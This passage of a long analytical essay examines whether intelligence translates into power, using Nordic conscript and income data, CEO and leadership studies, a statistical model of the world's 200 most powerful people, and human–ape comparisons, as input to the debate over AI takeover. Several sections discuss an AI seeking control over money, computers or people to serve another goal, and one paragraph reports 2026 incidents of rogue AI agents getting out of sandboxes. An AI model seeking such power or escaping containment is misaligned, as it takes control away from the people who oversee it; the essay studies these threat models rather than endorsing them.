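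The results for chief executives are similar. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) linked the army's scores for more than a million Swedish men to records of who had run a company. The typical head of a large company was in about the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability, and in about the top 5 per cent when the interview score and height were included. Among managers with a better combination of these traits than the typical large-company chief executive, they found more than a hundred who never got such a job for every one who did.

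These results fit premise 2 rather well. Almost nobody with poor scores runs a large Swedish company, so ability works partly as an entry requirement. But there are far more able candidates than jobs, so something other than measured ability must decide among them, perhaps ambition, experience, contacts, or being in the right place when the previous chief executive left.

Studies of people who lead smaller groups have found much the same thing. In *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies pooled 151 samples from 96 sources. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, or 0.27 after a correction for restricted range. They considered this much lower than earlier researchers had believed. The studies measured, for example, whether someone emerged as a group's leader or was rated well for leading it. The correlation was stronger when leaders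 were under little stress and when they told their groups what to do.

Judge and his co-authors also found that leadership correlates more strongly with perceived intelligence than with scores on written tests. People may overrate the intelligence of anyone already in charge, or seeming clever may help people become leaders whether or not they are. In either case, an observer who judges leaders by talking to them will tend to think them more intelligent than their test scores indicate.

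Very high intelligence may even be a handicap for a leader. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the IQ of 379 managers from seven companies and asked the people who worked with them to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted something like this in the 1980s, arguing that followers find it hard to understand or identify with a leader much cleverer than they are. On this theory the best IQ for a leader depends on the group, so a person too clever to lead a sales team might do well leading a laboratory.

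The Antonakis result is close to the version of the objection that rests on granted power, since followers' reactions limit what a leader's intelligence can achieve. The evidence is thin where it matters most, because few managers in a sample of 379 will have an IQ far above 120. Colleagues also rated how the managers led, not what they got done. It is unclear whether the handicap would apply to a machine. A machine that understood its audience well enough could explain itself in simple terms, as a good teacher does. But very clever people could try this too, and if the result is right, they often fail.

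### Billionaires, prodigies and the people Yudkowsky met

The Scandinavian registers contain too few extremely powerful people to show much about them. The top 1 per cent of the Swedish income sample is about 600 men. In *Investigating America's Elite* (2013), the psychologist Jonathan Wai instead started with 2,254 prominent Americans and tried to estimate their ability. He counted people as being in the top 1 per cent of ability if they had attended a college or graduate school whose typical student had admission scores at that level. By this measure, about 45 per cent of billionaires were in the top 1 per cent, as were about 40 per cent of senators, federal judges and chief executives of the 500 largest companies, and about 20 per cent of members of the House of Representatives.

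If ability had nothing to do with these positions, each figure would be 1 per cent. But the name of a school is a poor substitute for a test score. Elite American colleges admit some students because their parents are rich, went there themselves or gave money, and others because they are good at sports such as rowing. A degree from one of these colleges can also help people gain power even if they were not especially clever students. Wai's method also misses brilliant people who went to a cheap college near home. The Swedish figures, which come from actual tests, make the typical chief executive of a large company look much more ordinary. America may select its elite more strictly than Sweden does, but Wai's method probably also makes the American elite look cleverer than it is.

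Other researchers have followed exceptional children into adulthood. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, found its members by giving 13-year-olds a college admissions test. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell (2014) followed up 1,650 members who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning. By about the age of 50, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or very large companies, and 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together, the 1,650 members held 681 patents.

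Each of these percentages is many times higher than among Americans in general, and about nine in ten members held none of the three positions. Defenders of the claim that intelligence brings power can also cite the same project's finding that members in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent earned doctorates, patents and high incomes more often than members in the bottom quarter. Greater mathematical ability evidently still brought benefits even at that level. But most of the successes were in universities, laboratories and law firms, where the work consists largely of using academic ability, and few of them involved commanding large numbers of people.

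An older study is less helpful than its fame suggests. In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began a study that followed about 1,500 Californian children, most with an IQ of 140 or more, for the rest of their lives. Many did well as professors, lawyers, scientists and businessmen, though none became a towering political figure. Two boys who scored too low on Terman's test to join the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won Nobel prizes in physics. When Terman compared the 150 most successful men with the 150 least successful, the groups' childhood IQs differed only slightly. The successful men were more persistent and confident, and they came from better-off families.

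Terman's study has well-known defects. He relied heavily on teachers to suggest children for testing, so he probably missed clever children whom teachers disliked, and he helped some of his subjects by writing letters of recommendation. Everyone in both the successful and unsuccessful groups had an extremely high IQ, so comparing the groups can show that persistence and family mattered among such people, but not how they would have fared with an IQ of 100.

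Mensa is weaker evidence still. It admits anyone who scores in the top 2 per cent on an approved test. Several million people in the United States alone are eligible, but only a small fraction of them join. Members join mostly for company and puzzles, and Mensa takes no political positions, so its lack of influence is unsurprising.

Grace also compares the kinds of clever people who become rich and famous. She notes that many of them, such as writers, actors, songwriters and comedians, succeed by displaying their intelligence. Scientists, engineers and programmers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, become very rich and famous less often. If intelligence were very useful for action, she argues, using it should pay at least as well as displaying it. She concedes that the pattern could be an accident of which professions give nearly all the rewards to a few winners. A comedian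 can sell the same performance to millions of people, while the benefits of an engineer's work often go to employers and customers. Her comparison may therefore reflect who collects the rewards of intelligence more than how much intelligence can do.

Yudkowsky had formed the opposite impression of the elite by 2008, when he wrote the post *Competent Elites*. He had read that venture capitalists were fools in suits, so he was surprised when one of them, Steve Jurvetson, refuted a bad analogy between immune systems and nanotechnology by explaining how natural viruses trade virulence against transmission. Yudkowsky later went to a private gathering where about half of the guests were chief executives, and found them much smarter than ordinary people. He thought they understood difficult topics faster, made fewer mistakes and accepted suggestions more readily. He guessed that executives have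 a rare ability to work without anyone above them to catch their errors.

Members of Congress impressed him less. He ranked the few he had met level with partners at lesser-known venture capital firms, below hedge-fund managers and well below Jurvetson. If he is right, the people he met with the most formal authority were not the cleverest, which is roughly what the sceptics say.

Yudkowsky admits that his sample was extremely biased, since he met only the sort of powerful people who would invite him to things. He had never been to a gathering at the level of the World Economic Forum and did not know whether the people there would be more or less impressive. One reader replied that he was relying on an intuitive sense of who "sparkles", and another that chief executives get their jobs partly by appearing smart and inspiring others. The finding by Judge and his co-authors about perceived intelligence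 supports these readers. Yudkowsky also commented that the men at the gathering he attended were noticeably taller than average, and took this as a sign that something besides competence had helped them.

He also claimed that large amounts of money seem to attract smart people, with hedge funds as his example. The Swedish test scores allow a partial check of this claim. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm and colleagues found no evidence that talent in the financial sector had improved, either on average or at the top, while its wages rose extraordinarily over several decades. People in finance may still be cleverer than most, but the researchers concluded that their pay increasingly exceeded what their skills would explain.

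The disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky is therefore smaller than it looks. Grace says that the powerful are only a little cleverer than others, while Yudkowsky says that they are visibly cleverer. The Swedish chief executives, at about the top 17 per cent, fit either description. Yudkowsky's impression is good evidence against the idea that executives are fools who rose by flattery. It doesn't show how many equally clever people were never invited, and the count of Swedish managers suggests that there were a great many.

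### Cause, family background and power outside the registers

The effect of intelligence on success may be smaller than the correlation between them. Because the conscripts took their tests years before their peak earnings, a good job cannot have raised their scores, but family background could have raised both. Parents with money and education can give a child better schools and, later, useful introductions, so a clever son of a wealthy family may owe his career to his intelligence or to his family. Dal Bó and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing people with similar backgrounds, but such people can still differ in other ways, such as their health and the company they keep.

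For the question about AI, whether intelligence causes income and power matters more than how closely they are correlated. The worry is about a machine with much more intelligence and no family, school or social class. If part of the link between test scores and income is really a link between family and income, that part might not hold for a machine. But where the link among people is weak, the reason may be circumstances that hold clever people back and need not apply to a machine, such as the years a person spends training for one profession.

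These studies also rarely separate people who wanted power and failed to get it from people who never tried. Finland's army, however, gave its conscripts a personality test of 218 yes-or-no questions, which includes a scale for motivation to lead. Terviö found that an overall score from this test rose with earnings in almost the same way as the cognitive score did. The two scores correlated at 0.41, so each measures much that the other does not. This fits the idea that money goes to people with several strengths at once. The similarity between the curves may be slightly exaggerated, because Terviö weighted the parts of each test to predict earnings as well as possible. For the cognitive test, he could check the curve against the army's own nine-point scale, which gave the same shape.

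Income and office do not capture many kinds of power. A general, a party organiser, a newspaper owner or the leader of a religious movement may have enormous influence on a modest official salary. Company founders often hold most of their wealth in shares, and Terviö points out that the Finnish tax system rewards people who turn earnings into capital income. Some very powerful owners could therefore look like moderately paid employees. Statistics Finland also replaces each wage in the top 1 per cent with the median for that group, which hides the difference between a well-paid dentist and the head of a multinational. Keuschnigg and colleagues used job prestige as a proxy for power, since they think people in prestigious jobs have the most economic and political power, but professors rank high on prestige scales and do not rule anyone.

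Sweden, Finland and Norway are also unusual in being small, peaceful democracies with good public schools. Keuschnigg and colleagues cite figures showing that the top 1 per cent of earners received 9 per cent of national income in Sweden and 20 per cent in the United States, so exceptionally able people may have less to gain in Sweden. Their sample contains only men. Nobody has comparable data on the ruling circles of a dictatorship or a country in civil war, where a person might rise through cunning, violence or loyalty to the right patron. Data on Swedish municipal councils are therefore of little use for explaining how Xi or Putin came to power.

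All these studies compare people with other people, and Yudkowsky thinks the differences between people are too small to be good evidence about a larger gap. Grace disputes this using chess. The best and worst players differ by about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, by a rough estimate from an online forum. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Human skill at chess covers a wide range, and by analogy human intelligence might too. But chess ratings measure only how often a player wins at chess, and no one has a similar scale for comparing a professor, a president and a machine. Without one, we cannot tell from the income and leadership studies how far to extend their curves beyond the cleverest person in the sample.

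## What a modest correlation predicts about who holds the most power

Studies of income and leadership mostly put the correlation between intelligence and success at 0.2 to 0.3. Geniuses would be scarce in high office even if every additional IQ point made people more powerful, and a short calculation shows why. Sceptics can overlook this when they take the low correlation and the shortage of geniuses at the top as signs that intelligence hardly matters.

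### Two hundred people out of eight billion

Suppose that everyone on Earth has a score for intelligence and a score for power, and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (IQ tests set the standard deviation at 15 points, so an intelligence score of 2 is an IQ of 130.) If the correlation between the scores is r, and the two curves fit together in the simplest way, then for each person:

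intelligence = r × power + √(1 − r²) × everything else

"Everything else" is another bell-curve score, unrelated to power. The square root keeps the standard deviation of intelligence at 1, because r² and 1 − r² add up to 1. The equation describes how the scores are correlated and does not imply that power makes people clever. It is equally true if the words "intelligence" and "power" are swapped.

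Among people whose power score is z, "everything else" averages 0, so their intelligence scores average r × z, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

The 200 most powerful of 8 billion people are one in 40 million. If power follows a bell curve, each of them is at least 5.45 standard deviations above the mean in power, and their average is about 5.62. If the correlation between power and intelligence is 0.3, their average intelligence is 0.3 × 5.62, or 1.69 standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of about 125, which about one person in 22 reaches. The standard deviation of their IQs would be √(1 − 0.09) = 0.954 times the population's, or 14 points, so about two-thirds of the 200 would have IQs between 111 and 140.

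The most powerful people in this imaginary world are bright, but few are geniuses. Suppose a genius is someone in the top one in 10,000 for intelligence, which means an IQ of about 156. The world has 800,000 such people. About one in 60 of the most powerful would be geniuses, or roughly three of the 200. If intelligence and power were unrelated, the expected number would be 0.02. Geniuses are therefore more than 150 times as common among the powerful as they would be by chance, but all except about three of the 800,000 hold no such power.

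The same calculation for other correlations gives these results:

| Correlation (r) | Average IQ of the 200 | Geniuses among the 200 | A genius's chance of being one of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.02 | 1 in 40 million |
| 0.1 | 108 | 0.15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 0.3 | 125 | 3.3 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 0.5 | 142 | about 30 | 1 in 27,000 |

Even if the correlation were 0.5, well above what the studies of income and leadership found, about 170 of the 200 would not be geniuses. Finding no geniuses among the 200 would rule out a correlation of 0.5, but would not distinguish 0.1 from 0.

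If intelligence and power correlate at 0.3, the smartest person in the world would most likely be a little over 1.9 standard deviations above average in power, or around the 97th percentile. More than 200 million people would still have more power.

These results depend heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common something is before one knows anything else. Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world also has to be judged against a base rate. If the world has a million physicists, chance alone would put an average of 0.025 of them among the 200 most powerful people. Angela Merkel, who trained as a physicist and led Germany for sixteen years, is enough to bring the count above that. One example chosen after the fact proves little, but the small number of physicists in power is not evidence that studying physics is a handicap.

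Nobody has IQ scores for the 200 most powerful people, so the prediction for them is untested. The equation is fairly accurate at a less extreme level. If income is placed on a bell curve, the top 1 per cent of earners average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.3 predicts that they are 0.8 standard deviations above average in intelligence. In the Finnish and Norwegian records, they were about one standard deviation above the median earner.

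### Why the cleverest are seldom at the top

Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why the best on one measure are rarely the best on another, even when the two are correlated. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in the league. Basketball also takes agility and coordination, and there are so few men of extreme height that not many of them are outstanding at those too.

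In Lewis's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated to each other. He compares ten people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence with 500 who are 3 above. Both groups are average in conscientiousness, but about 11 of the 500 will be at least 2 standard deviations above average in it, so their two scores will add up to 5 or more. Only one or two of the ten will reach that total. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, less intelligent group, even though intelligence accounts for half of the variation in wealth in this model.

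Lewis adds a rule of thumb that someone 4 standard deviations above average on one trait will on average be 2 above average on a trait that correlates with it at 0.5. He calls the 0.5 an R-square, which is the share of variation in one trait that the other accounts for. But the rule uses the correlation, r, and an r of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

In the calculation about the 200, each extra point of intelligence raises the expected power score by the same amount. Like Lewis's model, it includes no penalty for being too clever and no level beyond which intelligence stops helping. Geniuses would therefore be rare in power even if the returns to intelligence never diminished, so their rarity can't support the version of the objection that rests on diminishing returns. A sceptic who wants to show diminishing returns needs other evidence, such as the flat stretch at the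 top of the Swedish earnings curve. Lewis guesses that hidden trade-offs are common, and that a very high IQ might, for instance, bring a greater risk of mental illness. But he thinks it would be odd if a separate trade-off explained every case, including the fact that the smartest parents do not have the smartest children.

Studying only people who have succeeded is also misleading. A senator who is not especially clever probably got elected through unusual charm, energy or connections, while a brilliant one may have needed less of these. Intelligence and charm may therefore seem negatively correlated among senators, even if they are unrelated or positively correlated in the population.

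### If the extremes come together

Real power does not follow a bell curve, since a few people have far more of it than everyone else. But the calculation uses only people's rank, so giving the most powerful person a score of 6.4 instead of a vastly larger number does not change who is in the top 200.

The result does depend on how the two rankings are related at the extremes. Statisticians describe this with a *copula*, which, as *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas* (2010) explains, models how variables depend on each other separately from each variable's own distribution. The calculation assumes the simplest copula, in which the link between the rankings fades towards the extremes. In a common alternative based on Student's t-distribution, extreme values tend to occur together. With the same correlation of 0.3 and a fairly strong version of this effect (four degrees of freedom), about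 two-thirds of the 200 would be geniuses, rather than only three people. But about a fifth would be among the *least* intelligent one in 10,000, because this copula also links great power with very low intelligence. That is an implausible description of the world's rulers, but it shows that the correlation alone does not determine the number of geniuses at the top.

Universal Prior's *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart* argues that extremes go together in some parts of life. Its example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a property millionaire and governor of California. If the world has 100,000 elite places and people reach them independently in each field, the expected number of people who are elite in four fields is about one in a hundred billion. Universal Prior counts four or five, including Benjamin Franklin and Silvio Berlusconi, but admits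 that the independence assumption is there only for contrast and that the fields were defined afterwards. The blog's explanation is that success in one field helps a person enter the next. The documentary *Pumping Iron* made Schwarzenegger famous in 1977, which helped him get the lead in *Conan the Barbarian*, and his later stardom helped him win the governorship.

This mechanism may well explain why power is so concentrated. But because it links one success to the next, it increases the advantage of intelligent people only if intelligence usually produces the first success. If luck usually does, it increases the advantage of lucky people, as in Denrell and Liu's simulation, where the most successful agents were not the most skilled.

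### Clever people who do not want to rule

"Everything else" in the equation includes whether somebody wants power and whether they get a chance at it. Suppose that geniuses try to gain power ten times less often than other people. The expected number of geniuses among the 200 would then fall from three to about 0.3, even though intelligence helped everyone who tried just as much as before. Unequal opportunity can also weaken the link between ability and power. For most of history, law and custom kept nearly all women out of office, however able they were. Family background would instead strengthen the correlation if it improved both test scores and careers. The raw correlation could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much intelligence helps someone who seeks power.

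Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years chief AI scientist at Meta, argues against fears of an AI takeover mainly on the grounds that AI would lack ambition. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an essay for Scientific American, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate others. He told TIME in January 2024 that intelligent systems need not want control, because the desire to dominate "is not correlated with intelligence at all". He said evolution gave humans this desire because they live in hierarchical groups, while orangutans, which he described as not social, lack it because it would be useless to them. In a similar post, reported by The Decoder, he said that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.

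His best-known example is Einstein. CoinGeek quotes him as telling the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists "would have been both rich and powerful, and they were neither". Einstein does fit the argument, since he declined the mostly ceremonial presidency of Israel when its government offered it to him in 1952. But if Einstein didn't want power, then his case, like that of Cegłowski's roommate, is no evidence about what intelligence could win for someone who did.

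The usual reply is that an agent can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Engineers who flood a valley to make a reservoir do so because it is the best place to store water, not because they want to dominate the farmers who live there. In the same way, an AI with some other goal might find that control over money, computers or people would help it reach that goal. It would then have reason to seek control if the improvement in its prospects outweighed the effort and risk of trying.

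Intelligence affects the odds of gaining power, and therefore whether it makes sense to try, so motive and ability are less separate than LeCun suggests. A genius who starts from an ordinary position has very poor odds of becoming one of the 200 most powerful people, so it is sensible not to try. If a machine had good odds, the same modest goal could give it a reason to seek power.

Grace doubts that this applies to most goals. She would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would in principle help, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is laughable. She agrees that takeover would probably be easier for an AI, but asks whether it would be easy enough to become the obvious plan. Short-term goals also weaken the case, since someone who cares only about winning their current chess game has no reason to accumulate money. A useful system also doesn't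 have to pursue its goal by every available route. She imagines a program that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of simple if-then rules, but would never look for a new and surprising way to do so. She thinks buyers may prefer systems like this if more single-minded ones keep causing damage.

These arguments make it less likely that a typical AI would seek power, but one exceptional system could be enough to cause trouble. TIME's interviewer made the same point to LeCun about people, saying that those with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that designers would set AI systems' goals, that nobody would buy one built to dominate, and that smarter, well-behaved AIs would take down any bad ones, as police and armies do. He may be right, but this argument is about whether people can keep control, and no longer depends on clever minds lacking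 ambition.

LeCun has not changed his mind since. In October 2026, Fortune published Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their systems. A leak could explain how an agent got out, but not why it did so. Later in October, LeCun said in Seoul that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, the Korean journalist Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the news site iNews24. This too suggests that intelligence has something to do with control.

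### How wide the human range is

A weak correlation is harder to interpret when a study covers only a narrow range of intelligence. Suppose that intelligence and power correlate at 0.3 among all people, and that a researcher studies only those clever enough to join Mensa. The standard deviation of intelligence in this group is only a third of the whole population's, and the correlation falls to about 0.10. Each IQ point still predicts the same difference in power, but these people differ by fewer points, while their luck, families and ambitions vary as much as anyone's. A study of a hundred professors could easily find no link.

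Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies this idea to the whole species. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He prefers a scale that extends much further to the right, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost touching. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, that they differ by something like minor adjustments to an engine, and that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. When Yudkowsky showed a version of this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

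If Yudkowsky is right that the human range of intelligence is narrow, comparing a professor with a president is like comparing two Mensa members. Grace used chess ratings to argue that the range is wide.

*The range of human intelligence*, from Grace's project AI Impacts, adds evidence from other fields. It cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, which found that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students, a third of the entrants scored zero while somebody scored 100. Programs also took a long time to cross the human range in games other than chess. In Go, they took around 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. If all humans were crowded into a narrow band, programs should have passed through it quickly.

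Those figures come from older programs that mostly played one game each. Language models have crossed the range of human ability much faster in some areas. In 2021 they got most secondary-school math competition problems wrong, and by July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* objects that chess ratings reflect training as well as general intelligence. A grandmaster has studied chess for decades, and so could be far better at it than a beginner of similar general intelligence. This is a fair objection to using chess as a measure of intelligence, but it weakens the sceptic's case less, because training also affects power. If people of similar intelligence can differ so much in what they achieve, intelligence is only one of the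 things that matter.

AI Impacts warns against concluding much from how widely human ability varies. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, so some people's brains would work less well than others' even if it were extremely hard to design a better brain. Similarly, removing a random part from a machine often makes it worse, but that isn't evidence about whether adding a part would make it better. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considers the same explanation but finds it incomplete, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the difference between that person and Einstein, though chess can't be used to test this because it gives no measure of a mouse's ability.

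Yudkowsky and Grace are partly talking about different things, since he compares the designs of brains and she compares how well people perform. Both can be right, because similar designs can perform differently. For example, runners with nearly identical bodies can differ fourfold in how fast they run a mile. The argument about power depends on how much an agent can get done against opposition, which neither of them has measured.

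A gap that looks small on a performance scale can also be decisive. The chess program Stockfish has a rating of very roughly 3,600, about 750 points above the champion Magnus Carlsen, who is some 2,000 points above a beginner. Under the rating formula, Carlsen would score only about one point in 75 games against Stockfish.

### Beyond the cleverest person

The table is based on data about people, but it would be a reasonable guide to an AI that had a genius's intelligence, an average person's luck, allies and ambition, and no way to multiply its efforts. Such an AI would be very unlikely to rank with the 200 most powerful people.

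Extending the line further gives unreliable answers. A machine 20 standard deviations above the human average would have an expected power score of 0.3 × 20, or 6, which only about eight people on Earth reach. Someone worried about AI could quote this figure as a warning, but extending the flat Swedish curve instead would predict a machine with no more power than a well-paid manager. We can't tell from the data which prediction is better, because among 8 billion people almost nobody is more than about 6 standard deviations above average.

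It is not even clear what 20 standard deviations would mean. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so a score of 400 does not correspond to any possible measurement. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that talk of intelligence growing along a curve makes sense only if intelligence has a linear ordering, meaning that of any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent. A system far better than people at mathematics but worse at judging motives has no obvious place in that order.

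A machine's other circumstances may also lie far outside the human range. Grace lists money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination as things that help in gaining power, and an AI might have none of them. Suppose these disadvantages put its "everything else" score at −2, lower than about 98 per cent of people's. An AI as intelligent as the most intelligent person alive would have a power score of about 0, the human average. If people gave it money and authority, its score would be near the top by the same equation.

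Grace also distinguishes having an advantage from gaining ground over time. She imagines Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who starts with more control over the world. Many arguments about AI assume that Charlotte's share of control will grow until she overtakes David, but Grace knows of no theoretical reason why it should. The income studies cannot settle this, because they compare people at one stage of a single career. If greater intelligence made someone's resources grow 2 per cent a year faster than a rival's, the ratio of their resources to the rival's would slightly more than double over a forty-year career and increase more than 2,000-fold over four hundred years.

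## Comparing species and societies: individual minds or shared knowledge

No person is vastly cleverer than everyone else, so evidence about larger gaps in intelligence has to come from other species. People have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and they decide how much forest chimpanzees have left to live in. A warning about machines based on this comparison assumes that people have this power because each of them is cleverer than each chimpanzee. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people instead owe their power mainly to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge, tools and customs that each generation learns from the one before and adds to.

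This process requires little genius. Learners copy the best hunter or cook in the camp, usually doing slightly worse than the original but occasionally slightly better, and other people copy the improvements. After many generations the group has skills that nobody in it could have invented or can fully explain. One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Women in the Colombian Amazon grate it, wash it and let it stand for days before they bake it. The poisoning these steps prevent can take years to appear, so a clever newcomer could skip the tedious ones for a long time without noticing any harm. Henrich thinks that culture also changed the human body. Cooking and grinding partly broke down food before people ate it, which allowed smaller guts and larger brains, and larger brains could hold more culture.

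Grace illustrates the idea by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans and owns electronics that he could not make. Grace attributes much of Bob's advantage to the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also has banks and instant messages to help him cooperate with strangers, while Alice had at best an occasional meeting of several tribes. A machine as clever as one human, without a society behind it, should therefore do about as well as Alice.

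The example shows that the century someone lives in matters far more than how clever they are compared with other people. But because Alice and Bob both have human minds, it does not show that individual minds hardly matter. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee named Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their infant son, Donald. Gua never learned to speak, but Donald began to copy her food barks. Culture evidently requires a certain kind of mind. For machines, the important question is whether any amount of intelligence beyond that requirement brings a comparable gain.

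### Other animals

If cleverer species generally came to control less clever ones, there should be examples besides humans. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings. Elephants and gnats want few of the same things, so chimpanzees and leopards are a better test, because they share forests and leopards eat chimpanzees. An online post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, observes that chimpanzees do not dominate leopards or lions, which quite often kill them. The writer, who claims no expertise, infers that some qualitative divide separates humans from other animals, and considers it an open question whether another separates humans from future machines.

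One reader of the post cites a 1973 model by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals contest something worth *V*, and losing a serious fight does harm *C*, which is greater than *V*. Backing down is better when most animals fight, and fighting is better when most back down, so the population settles where a share *V*/*C* of the animals are fighters. The model does not reward cleverness, and an animal that plainly cannot back down will beat a cleverer one that can. Human power over chimpanzees does not fit the model, because people who clear a forest run almost no risk of injury from the chimpanzees in it. Opponents in the model have a reason for restraint while they can hurt each other, so it would apply to a machine for as long as people could still seriously harm it.

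Davis's remark about the elephant and the mouse raises the same difficulty. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms and a mouse's less than half a gram, but elephants do not decide what happens to mice. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have built cities and made antibiotics. Power clearly does not rise smoothly with brain size, but size is a poor measure of intelligence. Most of an elephant's nerve cells are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many nerve cells as a human's. Davis writes that we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals, which makes his comparison as uncertain as Bostrom's.

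MIRI replied that the advantages Bostrom expects of a machine, such as running much faster than a brain, have little in common with the differences between mammals. They would also be hard for evolution to produce, so we can infer little from their absence in nature. This is a fair answer to Davis, but it weakens the defender's case. If no pair of animals resembles a person and a superintelligence, then humans and chimpanzees do not either, and that comparison made the claim seem plausible to many people.

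Individual brains also don't easily explain the timing of human success. Another reader of the post quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that gave people much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that the gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence.

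Chapman is surely right about recent centuries, but he exaggerates how weak early humans were. Long before farming began (about 12,000 years ago), people had fire and spears, hunted animals much larger than themselves, and had reached Australia and the Arctic, while chimpanzees stayed in African forests and woodlands. Another reply to the post similarly argues that early humans already depended on ways of preparing food they had to learn from one another. Culture was probably useful for a very long time before it produced anything as impressive as a city.

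### Apes and toddlers

If humans are simply more intelligent in general, small children should beat apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution after watching someone else, following a cue to a hidden reward, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

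On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74 per cent of the time, and the two ape species 33 to 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that skill at learning from others sets young humans apart, and that most of the other abilities of human adults grow out of it. Part of this skill is careful copying. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, great apes who watch someone use a tool seem to attend to the result, while children can copy the actions as well. A person who copies actions can prepare manioc safely without understanding the reason for each step.

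Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that the children and apes differed in much more than species. Only the apes took the tests in cages. The children had grown up among people who point at things and hand them over, while the apes knew their keepers but had not been raised that way. The children were two years old, and the apes were between 3 and 21. In an earlier pointing experiment by other researchers, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, but the researchers averaged the two apes' scores with those of apes from institutions.

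These criticisms may well mean that apes can learn more from people than the scores suggest. But they do not support the idea that humans are cleverer all round from the start, since the chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks despite their disadvantages. The difference could also arise in infancy. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a proposal that human babies learn to attend to other people because they cannot yet move around, whereas young chimpanzees can explore by themselves.

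A more serious worry is that the tests may miss much of what large brains are good for. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes, which have much larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens, whose brains weigh around 15 grams. Brain size may matter little for such tasks, or the tasks may be too easy to reveal the advantages of a larger brain. If they are too easy, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weak evidence that their general intelligence is equal.

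Social learning and individual intelligence may also have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species with those of the Bornean species, which is more solitary in the wild. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and explored more cautiously, as we would expect if animals with more chances to learn from each other evolve to be better at learning alone. If the same happened to humans, brains and culture each made the other more useful, and it makes little sense to ask which of them made humans powerful.

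### Stranded explorers and lost tools

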